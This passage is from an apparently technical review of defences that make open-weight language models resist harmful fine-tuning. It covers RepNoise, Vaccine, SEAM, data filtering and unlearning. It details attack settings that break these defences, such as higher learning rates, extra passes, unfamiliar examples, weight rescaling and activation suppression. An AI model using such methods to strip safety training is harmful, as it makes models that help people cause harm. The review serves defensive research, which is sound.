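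| Model | $3\times10^{-5}$, 1,000 | $3\times10^{-5}$, 10,000 | $6\times10^{-5}$, 1,000 | $6\times10^{-5}$, 10,000 | $8\times10^{-5}$, 1,000 | $8\times10^{-5}$, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Adversarial loss | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.38 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Vaccine ($\rho=1$) | 0.28 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
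| Security Vectors | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| RepNoise | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Untrained network | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.84 | 0.47 | 0.82 |

At the lowest learning rate, increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 10,000 examples removed almost all the protection that the adversarial loss and Vaccine provided. The score rose from 0.26 to 0.70 with the adversarial loss and from 0.28 to 0.73 with Vaccine. At $8\times10^{-5}$, these models were already close to the undefended model's level after 1,000 examples, so the other 9,000 added little. An attacker could reach that level by training for longer or by raising the learning rate, as the trainability explanation predicts for a defence that only delays the attack.

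More data doesn't always substitute for a higher learning rate. In Security Vectors, a method for fine-tuning services, the provider trains an adapter on harmful data, then keeps it active but frozen while the customer's data train the rest of the model. The harmful loss therefore starts low, which leaves little to learn. An attacker who holds the weights would leave the adapter out. With the adapter in place, training on 10,000 examples at a learning rate of $3\times10^{-5}$ raised harmfulness only to 0.08, while 1,000 examples at $8\times10^{-5}$ raised it to 0.52, even though the product of learning rate and steps was almost four times larger in the first case.

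The last row shows a network with random weights, which had never learned any language before the attack. After training on 10,000 examples, it scored 0.82 to 0.86, higher than the real model under the same attacks. Rosati and colleagues explain that it was imitating the harmful text in the dataset. Part of any rise in score with more data could therefore come from imitation, which the classifier can't distinguish from useful help.

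RepNoise scored between 0.08 and 0.13 in all six attacks. Each defence in the table had trained on the same examples the attacker used, which is the best case for a defender. But when Rosati and colleagues trained RepNoise on 5,000 examples and attacked it with 5,000 others, it still scored no more than 0.12, so the result didn't depend on the defender having seen the exact attack data.

How well RepNoise resisted attacks depended on how much data the defender had. With only 1,000 pairs for the defence, increasing the attack from 1,000 to 10,000 examples raised harmfulness from 0.28 to 0.68 at the lowest learning rate. With 2,500 pairs, RepNoise resisted every attack except the strongest, 10,000 examples at a learning rate of $8\times10^{-5}$, which raised harmfulness to 0.68. With 5,000 pairs, harmfulness after that attack was 0.00, though a weaker attack gave an unexplained 0.4. The 0.00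 may not show that the defence worked, because in another of the paper's experiments, scores of exactly zero came from models that no longer wrote fluently.

### How RepNoise fails

In an appendix, Rosati and colleagues report attacks that break the version of RepNoise in the table. Training on 10,000 examples at a learning rate of $3\times10^{-4}$ raised its harmfulness to 0.74, the level of an undefended model. This rate is almost four times the highest in the table, but the quality of the model's text broke down only above $8\times10^{-4}$. They left these attacks out of the main results because they wanted to show settings in which other methods had some success. They say the method's main limitation is that higher learning rates and more data can defeat it.

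They also broke it with a second pass over the same 10,000 examples, at learning rates of $8\times10^{-5}$ and above. One pass at $8\times10^{-5}$ had left the model at 0.12. This is better evidence about longer training than the table provides, because the attacker had no new examples. The comparison still doesn't fully isolate the effect of longer training, since the learning rate schedule stretches with the length of the run, which keeps the rate high for more steps.

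The extra pass costs very little. One pass over 10,000 examples took 26 minutes on hardware that Rosati and colleagues priced at 1.40 Canadian dollars an hour, so two passes would fit within an hour. Building the defence took almost two hours. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that an attack may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars even if the model resists thousands of steps.

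RepNoise was also sensitive to the random seed:

| Attack | Seed 42 | Seed 7 | Seed 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6\times10^{-5}$, 1,000 examples | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| $8\times10^{-5}$, 1,000 examples | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.79 |
| $8\times10^{-5}$, 10,000 examples | 0.11 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

The main results all use seed 42, the only one of the three that survived the strongest attack. With seed 7, RepNoise appeared to succeed on the smaller dataset but failed completely on the larger one. The paper contradicts itself about seed 17, which resists three passes at a learning rate of $8\times10^{-5}$ according to the appendix on stronger attacks but fails after 1,000 examples at that rate according to the table. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge the sensitivity to seeds and say it is why they didn't report averages over them. With so much variation, one run per setting can't establish how many examples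 RepNoise withstands.

The choice of examples can matter more than their number. Rosati and colleagues trained the RepNoise model for 25 passes on 100 questions from HEX-PHI, the set of 330 harmful instructions that Qi and colleagues had used for testing. Its harmfulness score rose to 0.74, compared with 0.06 after the same training on 100 BeaverTails questions. HEX-PHI covers similar subjects to BeaverTails, but its questions differ in source and format, and some of its categories, such as malware, are missing from BeaverTails. When the researchers added the other 230 HEX-PHI questions to the defence, the score after the attack was 0.01.

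An attack with 100 unfamiliar examples therefore succeeded where one with 10,000 familiar examples had failed in the main experiment. This is consistent with the trainability explanation if RepNoise weakens the useful gradient only on text like the defender's. But it means that an attack's size is a poor measure of its strength when the defender and the attacker draw on the same dataset.

### Seventy-two longer attacks

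Zloczower and colleagues tracked six newer defences as a single attack continued, applying each defence to four models: Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Zephyr-7B-β. Four of the defences were anchoring defences (Vaccine, Booster, VAA and SAM-unlearning), and two were self-destruction defences (CTRAP and SDD).

The researchers attacked each of the 24 defended models with LoRA at peak learning rates of $10^{-5}$, $3\times10^{-5}$ and $10^{-4}$, for a total of 72 runs. They attacked the undefended originals in the same way in another 12 runs. Every run used the 9,000 examples and 3,375 steps described earlier, and they saved the model at 21 points between the first step and the last. At each point they collected answers to 1,000 harmful requests that were not in the training data and scored the answers with the small StrongREJECT judge. They also measured capability as the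 average accuracy on 600 questions from four multiple-choice tests.

In all 72 runs, the defended model ended more harmful than it was at release. The average increase was 0.372 on the judge's scale from 0 to 1, and individual increases ranged from 0.022 to 0.520. A rise in every score is by itself weak evidence against the defences, because scores would also rise under a defence that halved the damage, and an increase of 0.022 has little practical importance. Comparing defended and undefended models after the same attack is more informative.

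On Llama-3.1, the defences gave almost no protection in that comparison. At the highest learning rate, the six defended models ended with scores between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended model. CTRAP and SDD were among the six, so neither stopped the model from becoming harmful, though their designers would judge them by the change in its capability.

The attacker need not give up capability to make a model more harmful. At the highest learning rate, more training raised the harmfulness of Llama-2 with Vaccine from 0.013 to 0.393 and also raised its capability, measured on test questions, from 0.451 to 0.537.

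In most of the defended runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass through the data, over about the same amount of training text as in the undefended model. The defences in these runs therefore delayed the rise only briefly, if at all. Most of the failures would have shown up in a study that stopped after one pass.

The experiment gives limited evidence about the effect of the second and third passes. During the first 1,125 steps every batch contains new examples, so the numbers of examples and steps grow together. After that the run repeats the same examples, and only three of the 21 saved models come from this part. The learning rate is also declining by then. Under the paper's schedule, the third pass begins at about 30% of the peak rate and contributes only about 7% of the learning rate summed over the run. A curve that flattens near the end could mean that the model has nothing left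 to learn from the data, or only that the updates have become very small.

Zloczower and colleagues point out that their early measurements don't show the least training an attacker would need. The learning rate climbs from zero over the first 337 steps, so a model that still refuses at step 100 has been trained much more gently than it would be in an attack planned to last 100 steps.

### The runs that went differently

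VAA on Zephyr is the clearest exception. Harmfulness stayed at or below 0.069 throughout the attack at all three learning rates. If other models had behaved like this, the trainability explanation would be doubtful.

But the defended Zephyr was a much weaker model even before the attack. Its capability was 0.425, compared with 0.664 for the undefended version, and it fell to 0.378 by the end of the attack at the highest rate. StrongREJECT gives low scores to vague or incoherent answers as well as to refusals, so the model might have kept refusing, or it might have stopped refusing but been unable to say anything useful. The harmful loss during the attack would help to separate these cases, but the published curves cover only harmfulness and capability. Either way, a developer would lose more than a third of the model's measured capability, and Zloczower and colleagues say they can't tell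 whether the protection would survive a longer attack.

VAA gave a different result on Qwen3. At the highest learning rate, harmfulness reached 0.363 and then fell to 0.241, while capability dropped from 0.455 to 0.255, roughly the score from guessing on four-option questions. Longer training here made the model less useful to an attacker. VAA is not meant to work this way, but the model's capability fell at every learning rate. An attacker could have kept an earlier version, so the results throughout training matter, not just the final ones.

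CTRAP is meant to cause this kind of collapse, but on Zephyr it did so only weakly. At the highest learning rate, harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521, and capability fell from 0.574 to 0.501. That is a relative capability loss of about 13%, somewhat more than the 10% that Hossain and colleagues allow in their main results, although they measure capability differently. The resulting model was still far from useless. It had lost about a quarter of the original Zephyr's capability, and more than half of that loss came from the defence.

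Each combination of model, defence and learning rate ran with only one random seed, and all 72 runs used the same dataset in the same order on every pass, so they are not independent tests. Some individual results could change on a second attempt, given how much RepNoise varied between seeds. The overall pattern is less likely to change because it holds across four models and six defences.

The choice of defences also limits the conclusions. Zloczower and colleagues did not test TAR, RepNoise or any other defence from RepNoise's information-removal family. They trained the defended models themselves and adapted SAM-unlearning, which was designed to remove hazardous knowledge, to protect refusals instead, so its designers might object that this is no longer their method. For four of the defences, they chose the settings partly by accuracy on the same 600 questions they later used to measure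 capability, which may make those models look slightly more capable at release than they are.

### New examples or more passes?

The 72-run study varies how long the attacker trains but not how many distinct examples the attacker has. Separating their effects would require keeping the number of steps fixed and comparing a few examples repeated many times with many examples seen once. Researchers have done this for ordinary fine-tuning, with mixed results.

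Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison between adding data and repeating it, in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They trained models on long worked solutions and tested them on difficult maths and science questions. In their main comparison, every training run had 51,200 updates. Olmo3-7B averaged 17% after one pass over 51,200 solutions, 39% after 32 passes over 1,600, and 38% after 128 passes over only 400. The gains levelled off once the model could predict nearly every token of its training data. Too much repetition hurt the smaller Qwen3-4B, which peaked at 29% after eight passes and fell to 12% after 128.

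Much of the benefit of repetition came from learning to finish an answer. Olmo3-7B completed 24% of its solutions after a single pass and 89% after 32 passes. These solutions could run to 10,000 tokens, whereas Zloczower and colleagues cut their training texts off at 512. A model may therefore learn much less from repeating harmful question-and-answer pairs. If repetition helped as much in harmful fine-tuning, an attacker with a few hundred examples would be at no disadvantage, and a defender would gain little from harmful data being scarce.

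*Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) supports adding new examples over making more passes through the same ones. In its experiments, the loss on unseen text from the same task was lowest after about two passes, then rose as the model overfitted. Adding data lowered the loss, but four passes still wasn't the best choice. Extra passes also damaged other abilities. When Qwen3-8B was trained on one task, its accuracy at following explicit instructions, such as a required format, fell from 73% after two passes to 34% after eight. Using LoRA didn't prevent this damage.

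A long attack could make a model worse at doing what its user asks without lowering its score on a multiple-choice test of capability. Hossain and colleagues found that when an attack cut accuracy on MMLU-Pro by 10% or more, scores for instruction following, conversation, maths and coding usually fell by at least as much. This supports treating a drop on one test as a warning sign, but a steady score doesn't show that the model is still as good at doing what its user asks.

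Both studies report that after several passes the loss on unseen examples can rise while performance on the task holds steady or improves. A defended model under attack might likewise have a high harmful loss on new requests after many passes and still answer them, because the average loss penalises it heavily for being confident in wording that differs from the reference answers. Researchers who test a defence over several passes therefore need to read the model's answers as well as measure its loss.

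## Is trainability the right explanation?

Strong attacks have beaten most of the defences described so far, but this doesn't show why the defences failed, because any sensible explanation predicts that strong attacks will do better than weak ones. The trainability explanation is the narrower claim that gradients on harmful data keep lowering the harmful loss in a defended model. The two main rival explanations are that the defences hide harmful knowledge without removing it, and that their designers prepared for too weak an attacker.

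### Measuring trainability without circularity

To avoid circularity, trainability needs its own measure, such as how far the harmful loss falls per step compared with an undefended model under the same attack. Ideally, a measurement from one attack would predict the result of another. The recovery times for TAR come closest to this. The learning rate multiplied by the number of steps was nearly constant across three learning rates, so a researcher could have predicted two of the step counts fairly well from the third.

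Most studies don't report enough for such a test. Wang and colleagues, who proposed the trainability explanation, report harmfulness and general accuracy for their attacks, but not the harmful loss or the gradients during training. Rosati and colleagues' main results for RepNoise are also harmfulness scores, and the curves from Zloczower and colleagues' 72 attacks show only harmfulness and capability. Harmfulness scores can rise without harmful gradients, as they did when training on harmless examples weakened RepNoise's protection.

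The clearest evidence that harmful gradients can still work in a defended language model comes from TAR. Its harmful loss stayed above 7 throughout a 1,000-step attack, but fell smoothly towards zero when Qi, Wei and colleagues attacked it with a gentler start. The first TAR result seems to count against the explanation, as does Booster's harmful loss, which fell slowly over 2,000 steps. Both defences had made harmful gradients less effective, at least against those attacks. For most other defences, the claim that harmful gradients still work is an inference from harmfulness scores rather than loss curves.

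### The gradient plots

Wang and colleagues also computed gradients on 100 batches of harmful examples from BeaverTails and 100 batches of harmless ones from Alpaca. They used an undefended Llama-2-7b and versions protected by Booster, RepNoise and SEAM, their own self-destruction defence. A full gradient has billions of entries, so they kept only the part for one weight matrix in layer 12. They chose a middle layer because gradients there tend to be large. They then applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most, and plotted the gradients along the second and third of these directions.

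In the undefended model, the harmful and harmless gradients overlap. The researchers think this partly explains why even harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals. With Booster, the two groups are further apart, which would explain why it withstands a few harmful examples in a mostly harmless dataset, where the harmless majority determines the direction of training. RepNoise's harmful gradients are scattered, and with SEAM, the harmful and harmless gradients point in opposite directions.

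In the undefended model, harmful and harmless gradients overlap only when the first component is left out. Wang and colleagues excluded it because the two groups differ strongly along it in every model. The matrix also holds only about 0.25% of the model's weights. An appendix adds four components from layer 14, in which SEAM's groups are more than 90 degrees apart. However, PCA normally begins by subtracting the average of all the points. If the researchers did this for each model separately, the averages of two equally large groups would fall on exactly opposite sides of the centre in any model, so a wide angle would be weak evidence that SEAM's gradients oppose each other. The fall in their cosine similarity during SEAM's own training is better evidence.

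All the plots show released models before an attack has changed their weights. They also compare harmful gradients with harmless ones, whereas trainability depends on how harmful gradients affect the harmful loss. In SEAM, as in any model whose harmful gradient isn't zero, a small enough step against that gradient lowers the harmful loss. If the harmful and harmless gradients oppose each other, the same step raises the loss on harmless data. The plots are therefore better evidence about why SEAM loses capability under attack than about why RepNoise fails.

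The same data could answer a more relevant question. If $g_1,\dots,g_{100}$ are the harmful gradients, the ratio

$$\frac{\big\|\frac{1}{100}\sum_i g_i\big\|^2}{\frac{1}{100}\sum_i\|g_i\|^2}$$

is 1 when every batch pushes the weights in the same way, and about 0.01 when the directions are random. A value near 0.01 for RepNoise would mean that the updates mostly cancel out. A clearly higher value would support the claim that they add up to something an attacker can use.

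### Hidden knowledge

On the hidden-knowledge view, a defence leaves harmful knowledge in the weights and only stops the model from using it. An attacker then has to uncover the knowledge, which should take much less training than teaching it. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, start from a strict definition of removal. Take a fact that nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. A method has removed the fact only if it would have produced the same weights, apart from chance, had the other answer been true. If $Y$ is the answer and $U(\theta)$ the weights after removal, then

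$$I(U(\theta);Y)=0,$$

where $I$ is mutual information, as in the argument for RepNoise.

Nobody can compute this quantity for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an attack. They collect facts chosen so that knowing some doesn't help in guessing the others, apply an unlearning method to all of them, and retrain the model on four fifths of them. If the model can then answer questions about the remaining fifth, it must have kept those facts, because the retraining didn't include them.

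They tried this on Llama 3 8B with three methods: RMU, gradient ascent combined with training on text to be preserved, and training on wrong answers. Retraining on 628 questions raised accuracy on 157 others to at least 88% of what the original model scored after the same retraining. This percentage slightly overstates the attack's success, because guessing gets about a quarter of the questions right. If the original model scored 65%, 88% of that would be 57%, and the attack would have recovered about four fifths of the original model's accuracy above guessing.

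Deeb and Roger also made up birthdays for fictional people. A model that had never seen these birthdays got at most 31.2% of the held-out ones right after retraining on the rest, so the retraining itself teaches very little about them. When Deeb and Roger fine-tuned a model on the birthdays and then removed that knowledge with gradient ascent or training on wrong answers, retraining recovered less than 35% of the accuracy. A method can therefore pass the test, though this happened only with knowledge the model had learned late in training.

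Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, recovered knowledge with even less help. RMU had cut Zephyr-7B's accuracy on WMDP-Bio from 64.4% to 29.9%. Fine-tuning on ten examples of the harmless text that RMU is meant to preserve raised accuracy to 61.6%. The researchers also reached 64.7% without training, by suppressing certain directions in the model's activations while it ran. These are multiple-choice scores, and after some attacks the model chose the right letters but still wrote gibberish.

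Trainability on harmful data doesn't account for these results. It describes how quickly a model fits the attacker's examples, but the answers to Deeb and Roger's 157 held-out questions had to be in the weights already. Neither of these attacks on RMU used hazardous text to change any weights.

The hidden-knowledge explanation explains less about defences that protect refusals. Vaccine and Booster don't try to remove harmful knowledge, so that knowledge should still be there after an attack. An explanation of why these defences fail has to account for why the refusals disappear, and why they last longer at one learning rate than at another.

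### Too weak an attacker

The other rival explanation is that these defences fail when an attack differs from the ones their designers had in mind. Zloczower and colleagues argue a version of this, in which enough further training takes any model outside the conditions its defence prepared it for. This explanation differs from the trainability explanation mainly in its predictions for attacks that are unusual but not especially intense. Two earlier results fit the rival explanation well. Training on 100 questions from an unfamiliar source broke RepNoise when 10,000 familiar ones had not, and early versions of TAR failed when harmless training came before the harmful phase.

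The same problem affects how researchers test defences. Deeb and Roger tried their retraining attack on the RepNoise model with an unusually wide range of learning rates and training lengths. The best settings produced accuracy as good as retraining the original model did. Łucki and colleagues re-examined an automated prompt attack that earlier researchers had found ineffective against RMU. The noise RMU creates in the model's activations also disrupts the standard attack, and a version designed to avoid this problem raised accuracy from 29.9% to 53.9%.

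This explanation is hard to refute, because we can blame almost any failure afterwards on an attack that the designers didn't foresee. We can test it by changing the simulated attacker and measuring the effect. Tamirisa and colleagues did this with TAR and found that simulating longer attacks made the model resist for longer.

The three explanations differ on several observations:

| Observation | Trainability | Hidden knowledge | Weak attacker |
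|---|---|---|---|
| A higher learning rate shortens recovery by a predictable amount | Expected | Left open | Left open |
| Harmless training restores a harmful skill | Left open | Expected | Expected if the designers ignored such attacks |
| Facts return that the attacker never supplied | Left open | Expected | Left open |
| A small, unfamiliar attack succeeds where a large, familiar one failed | Left open | Left open | Expected |

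Researchers have made all four observations, though with different defences. The explanations can be true together. Hidden knowledge may be why harmful gradients stay effective, since a small change to the weights is enough to bring the knowledge back. To separate the two explanations, researchers need a model that never had the knowledge.

### Filtering the pretraining data

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained such models in *Deep Ignorance*. They removed documents related to biological threats from the training data, then trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their stricter filter dropped every document with at least two terms from a keyword list, which removed 8.4% of the documents in the main training phase. The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general tests.

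The researchers then attacked the models with 305 million tokens of scientific text on hazardous biology, over about 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with defences added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles the model's activations on hazardous text, but it didn't improve the filtered models' hazardous knowledge.

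The hidden-knowledge explanation predicts this, because a filtered model has little to uncover. The trainability explanation doesn't by itself account for the difference, because the filtered and unfiltered models had the same architecture and the same amount of training, on mostly the same text. It could do so only if harmful gradients were less effective in the filtered model, which O'Brien and colleagues didn't measure.

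The amount of resistance that filtering provides is less certain. O'Brien and colleagues used a single learning rate of $2\times10^{-5}$. At $3\times10^{-5}$, *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* needed only 126 steps to bring a Deep Ignorance model past 60% on WMDP-Bio. The two results aren't directly comparable, partly because the test is easy to game. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the full WMDP-Bio test right, so O'Brien and colleagues left out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also note that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms, and that an attacker who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run more. They expect good training data to be a bigger obstacle than computing power, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make.

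Filtering also doesn't seem to work for every kind of harm. When O'Brien and colleagues tested another group's models, the versions trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful content weren't consistently harder to attack than the unfiltered ones. They suggest that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small part of the training data, but not for tendencies such as toxicity or a willingness to comply, which require no special knowledge. If so, the success of Deep Ignorance is weak evidence about Vaccine, Booster and other defences that protect refusals.

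### No information, but one step from recovery

RepNoise and data filtering are both based on the idea that a model with no harmful information will be hard to make harmful. In the RepNoise paper, Rosati and colleagues stated a version of this idea as a theorem: the starting weights least likely to reach a harmful state are those whose activations contain the least information about the harmful text. In October 2026, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, four of whom worked on RepNoise, published a counterexample to the general idea.

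Let the input $X$ be $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and let the correct answer be $Y=X$. The model has one weight $a$ and outputs $aX$. At release $a=0$, so the output is 0 for both inputs and reveals nothing about the answer. In other words, the mutual information between output and answer is exactly zero. Because $X^2=1$, the squared loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(a)=\tfrac12(aX-Y)^2=\tfrac12(a-1)^2.$$

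Its gradient is $a-1$, which equals $-1$ at release. One gradient step with a learning rate of 1 gives

$$a_1=0-1\times(-1)=1.$$

The model now outputs $X$, which is always correct, so the loss is zero. At a learning rate of 0.1, each step would remove only a tenth of the remaining error, so bringing the loss from 0.5 to below 0.005 would take 22 steps. The amount of information at release is the same in both cases.

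The example also meets the condition for perfect filtering. If the model has a second weight for a harmless task, and the developer trains only that weight on harmless data, neither weight depends on the harmful examples. An attacker still needs just one step, and the harmless skill is unaffected.

Two models can even have the same outputs and the same lack of information but differ completely in trainability. Suppose the output is $abX$, with two weights. Both $(a,b)=(0,1)$ and $(0,0)$ give an output of zero. The gradient of the loss is

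$$\big((ab-1)b,\;(ab-1)a\big),$$

which equals $(-1,0)$ at the first point and $(0,0)$ at the second. One step takes the model from $(0,1)$ to $(1,1)$, where its answers are perfect, but a model at $(0,0)$ never moves. The protection at $(0,0)$ is fragile, though, because an attacker could free the model by changing $b$ slightly.

Conversely, a model can retain all the information about a harmful example and still give a gradient-based attack practically no head start. Imagine a one-weight model whose output is the weight itself, starting at zero. It trains at a learning rate of 0.1 on one harmful example, labelled $+1$ or $-1$, and then on 99 harmless examples labelled 0. The weight ends at about $+0.000003$ or $-0.000003$, so its sign still reveals the harmful label. But the attack begins with a loss of almost exactly 0.5, as it would if the model had never seen the harmful example.

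These models are far simpler than a language model, and the one-step example depends on the input already containing the answer, so the model only has to learn to pass it on. This is a fair picture of a skill that a model can build from what it already knows, but not of an arbitrary fact, such as the year an organisation began, which training on other facts can't supply. The October paper therefore doesn't contradict Deeb and Roger, whose held-out facts can return only if the model kept them.

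### Rescaling a filtered model

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues then tested the idea on the Deep Ignorance models. They rescaled the weights in the way described earlier, enlarging some and shrinking others so that the changes cancel out in the output. This leaves the model's answers and the information in its weights unchanged, but it changes the path that gradient descent takes.

The researchers fine-tuned every weight of the strictly filtered model and the unfiltered one on WMDP-Bio questions for 293 steps, and kept 100 questions for testing. They repeated the attack on a filtered model rescaled to learn faster and an unfiltered model rescaled to learn more slowly. Each figure for accuracy is an average over three runs:

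| Model | Training accuracy after 293 steps | Accuracy on held-out questions | Median steps to 60% training accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |

Rescaling removed the filtered model's entire disadvantage in training accuracy. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues conclude that filtering may provide little or no resistance once we take the scale of the weights into account, but their evidence doesn't support a conclusion that strong. On held-out questions, which matter more to an attacker, rescaling closed about 9 points of the 15-point gap between the two models. The remaining 6 points may be real or noise, given only 100 questions and three runs. The researchers also never tried to speed up the unfiltered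 model. An attacker could, and that might reopen the gap.

Other choices also limit what we can conclude. The study used one learning rate and plain SGD, whereas Adam partly compensates for the scale of gradients. The attack also trained the models on test questions rather than scientific text. The unscaled filtered model scored 45.3%, about what it would get by always choosing the longest answer, so some of the later improvement could come from learning how such questions work.

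The last row of the table supports a more modest conclusion, that slow recovery does not prove knowledge is gone. The slowed unfiltered model had kept everything it learned about hazardous biology, yet it scored lower on held-out questions than the filtered model did. Deeb and Roger had warned about this in 2024, because nobody knows how many steps a model without the knowledge would need, and some defences slow down training on purpose.

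A smaller experiment in the October paper is hard to reconcile with the hidden-knowledge explanation. The researchers taught BERT-Tiny, a language model with only two layers, to sort news articles into four topics, and then scrubbed its ability to recognise two of them. Relearning those topics took 252 steps on average, while a copy that had never learned to sort the articles needed only 75. If leftover knowledge determined the speed of relearning, the scrubbed model should have been faster. The comparison is imperfect because the untaught copy was also much worse at the other two topics. In a single further run, rescaling the scrubbed model cut its recovery time from 280 steps to 25.

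These rescaling experiments are the best evidence that trainability matters in its own right. They change how easily a model learns without changing its outputs or the information it contains, and recovery speeds up or slows down accordingly. But they cover only a filtered model, an unfiltered one and a tiny scrubbed classifier. To find out whether Vaccine, RepNoise and the other anchoring defences failed for the same reason, researchers would need to run a similar experiment on those models and record the harmful loss throughout the attack.

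## Defences that make harmful training destroy the model

At least one study has recorded the harmful loss of a RepNoise model throughout an attack. In *CTRAP*, Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned several versions of Llama-2-7b on 500 harmful examples, including one defended with RepNoise and one with NPO, a gentler form of gradient ascent. Both started with a higher harmful loss than a model without these defences, but the loss converged just as quickly. After about 400 steps, little difference remained in either loss or harmfulness. The trainability explanation predicts this result. Yi and colleagues similarly argue that removing particular knowledge can't stop a model that is good at learning in general.

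A defender who can't make harmful gradients useless can instead use a self-destruction defence, which lets those gradients work but makes the same updates ruin the model's general capability.

### MLAC and the first self-destructing models

The term "self-destructing models" comes from Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, who meant something milder by it. Their aim was a model so costly to adapt to one harmful task that an attacker would rather train a new model from scratch. They measure the attacker's head start with $n$ training examples as

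$$\mathcal{E}_n(\theta)=\max_{f\in\mathcal{F}}M\big(f(\theta,D_n)\big)-\max_{f\in\mathcal{F}}M\big(f(\theta_r,D_n)\big).$$

Here $M$ is performance on the harmful task, $D_n$ is the attacker's data, $\theta_r$ is a network with random weights, and $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of fine-tuning procedures the attacker has the resources to try. If the value is zero or below, the released model is no better a starting point than the random network.

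MLAC (meta-learned adversarial censoring) simulates an attack of several steps, then adjusts the starting weights to raise the harmful loss after the attack. At the same time, it trains the model on a task the defender wants to keep. The simulated attacker learns its own learning rate and output layer, which makes the simulated attack harder to defend against.

When a task has only two possible answers, maximising the loss can produce a model that is always wrong, and an attacker only needs to reverse its answers to get the right ones. MLAC therefore corrects the simulated attacker's outputs for such reversals before measuring the loss.

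Henderson and colleagues tested MLAC on BERT-tiny, a very small language model, using short professional biographies. They wanted the model to recognise a person's profession but not their gender. They replaced the pronouns with "they" and "their", because otherwise even a random network could learn to identify gender with over 90% accuracy from ten examples. For each attack they tried 50 combinations of settings. The MLAC model learned to identify gender about as slowly as a random network, and it still recognised professions well. Raising the harmful loss only at the released weights, without simulating an attack, gave no visible protection. Simulating attacks of 16 steps was enough to resist attacks of up to 1,000 steps.

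An attack on the MLAC model failed to teach it the harmful task, but nothing in the method makes the attack damage the model's other abilities, so the model did not self-destruct in the sense that later papers intend. The experiment also involved one small model and one narrow task, and the defender had trained on the same task that was to be preserved. Wang and colleagues argue that models trained with MLAC remain vulnerable to large learning rates because the method doesn't link the harmful objective to the benign one.

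### How SEAM links the two objectives

SEAM, the defence that Wang and colleagues proposed alongside the trainability explanation, creates this link through the directions of two gradients. Let $g_h$ be the gradient of the harmful loss and $g_b$ the gradient of the benign loss, which is the average loss on ordinary requests and helpful answers. An attack step moves the weights by $-\eta g_h$. If the step is small, it changes the benign loss by approximately

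$$-\eta\,g_h\cdot g_b.$$

Suppose that a model has only two weights, that $g_h=(3,4)$, and that the learning rate is 0.01. The attack step then lowers the harmful loss by about 0.25. Its effect on the benign loss depends on the angle between the gradients:

| Benign gradient $g_b$ | Cosine similarity with $g_h$ | Change in harmful loss | Change in benign loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(4,3)$ | 0.96 | −0.25 | −0.24 |
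| $(4,-3)$ | 0 | −0.25 | 0 |
| $(-4,-3)$ | −0.96 | −0.25 | +0.24 |

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. SEAM trains the model to make the cosine similarity between the gradients of the harmful and benign losses as negative as possible, so that lowering the harmful loss raises the benign one.

The effect should also work in reverse, with harmless fine-tuning raising the harmful loss. One of Wang and colleagues' tests is consistent with this. After fine-tuning on requests that sound sensitive but are harmless, the SEAM model refused 98% of unsafe test requests, compared with 90% for the undefended model. It also wrongly refused fewer safe requests, 8% compared with 14%.

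A negative cosine doesn't guarantee much damage, because it doesn't depend on the lengths of the gradients. If the benign gradient in the last row were 100 times shorter, the cosine would still be −0.96, but the attack step would raise the benign loss by only 0.0024. A well-trained model usually has a small average gradient on ordinary text, so it collapses only if the benign gradient grows as the attack moves the weights.

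The full objective has two more terms:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SEAM}}=-\log\mathcal{L}_h+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_s+\beta\,\frac{g_h\cdot g_b}{\|g_h\|\,\|g_b\|}.$$

The first term raises the harmful loss, using the same logarithm and layer-by-layer method as RepNoise. A high starting loss alone delays the attacker only a little, but SEAM also uses it to make the attacker take more steps, each of which can further damage the model. The second term is the refusal loss, computed on refusals that GPT-4o wrote. Wang and colleagues found that this term preserved the model's capability better than training on harmless data did.

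SEAM's training ran for 500 steps on 4,000 harmful pairs from BeaverTails and 4,000 harmless ones from Alpaca, with $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.01$. It had little effect on Llama-2-7b's performance on harmless tasks. The model's average accuracy on the four general tests was 50.8%, compared with 51.6% for the original. After fine-tuning on school maths, it solved 17.3% of the test problems, compared with 18.8% for the original, and it learned to classify sentiment equally well.

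### Training on an angle without second derivatives

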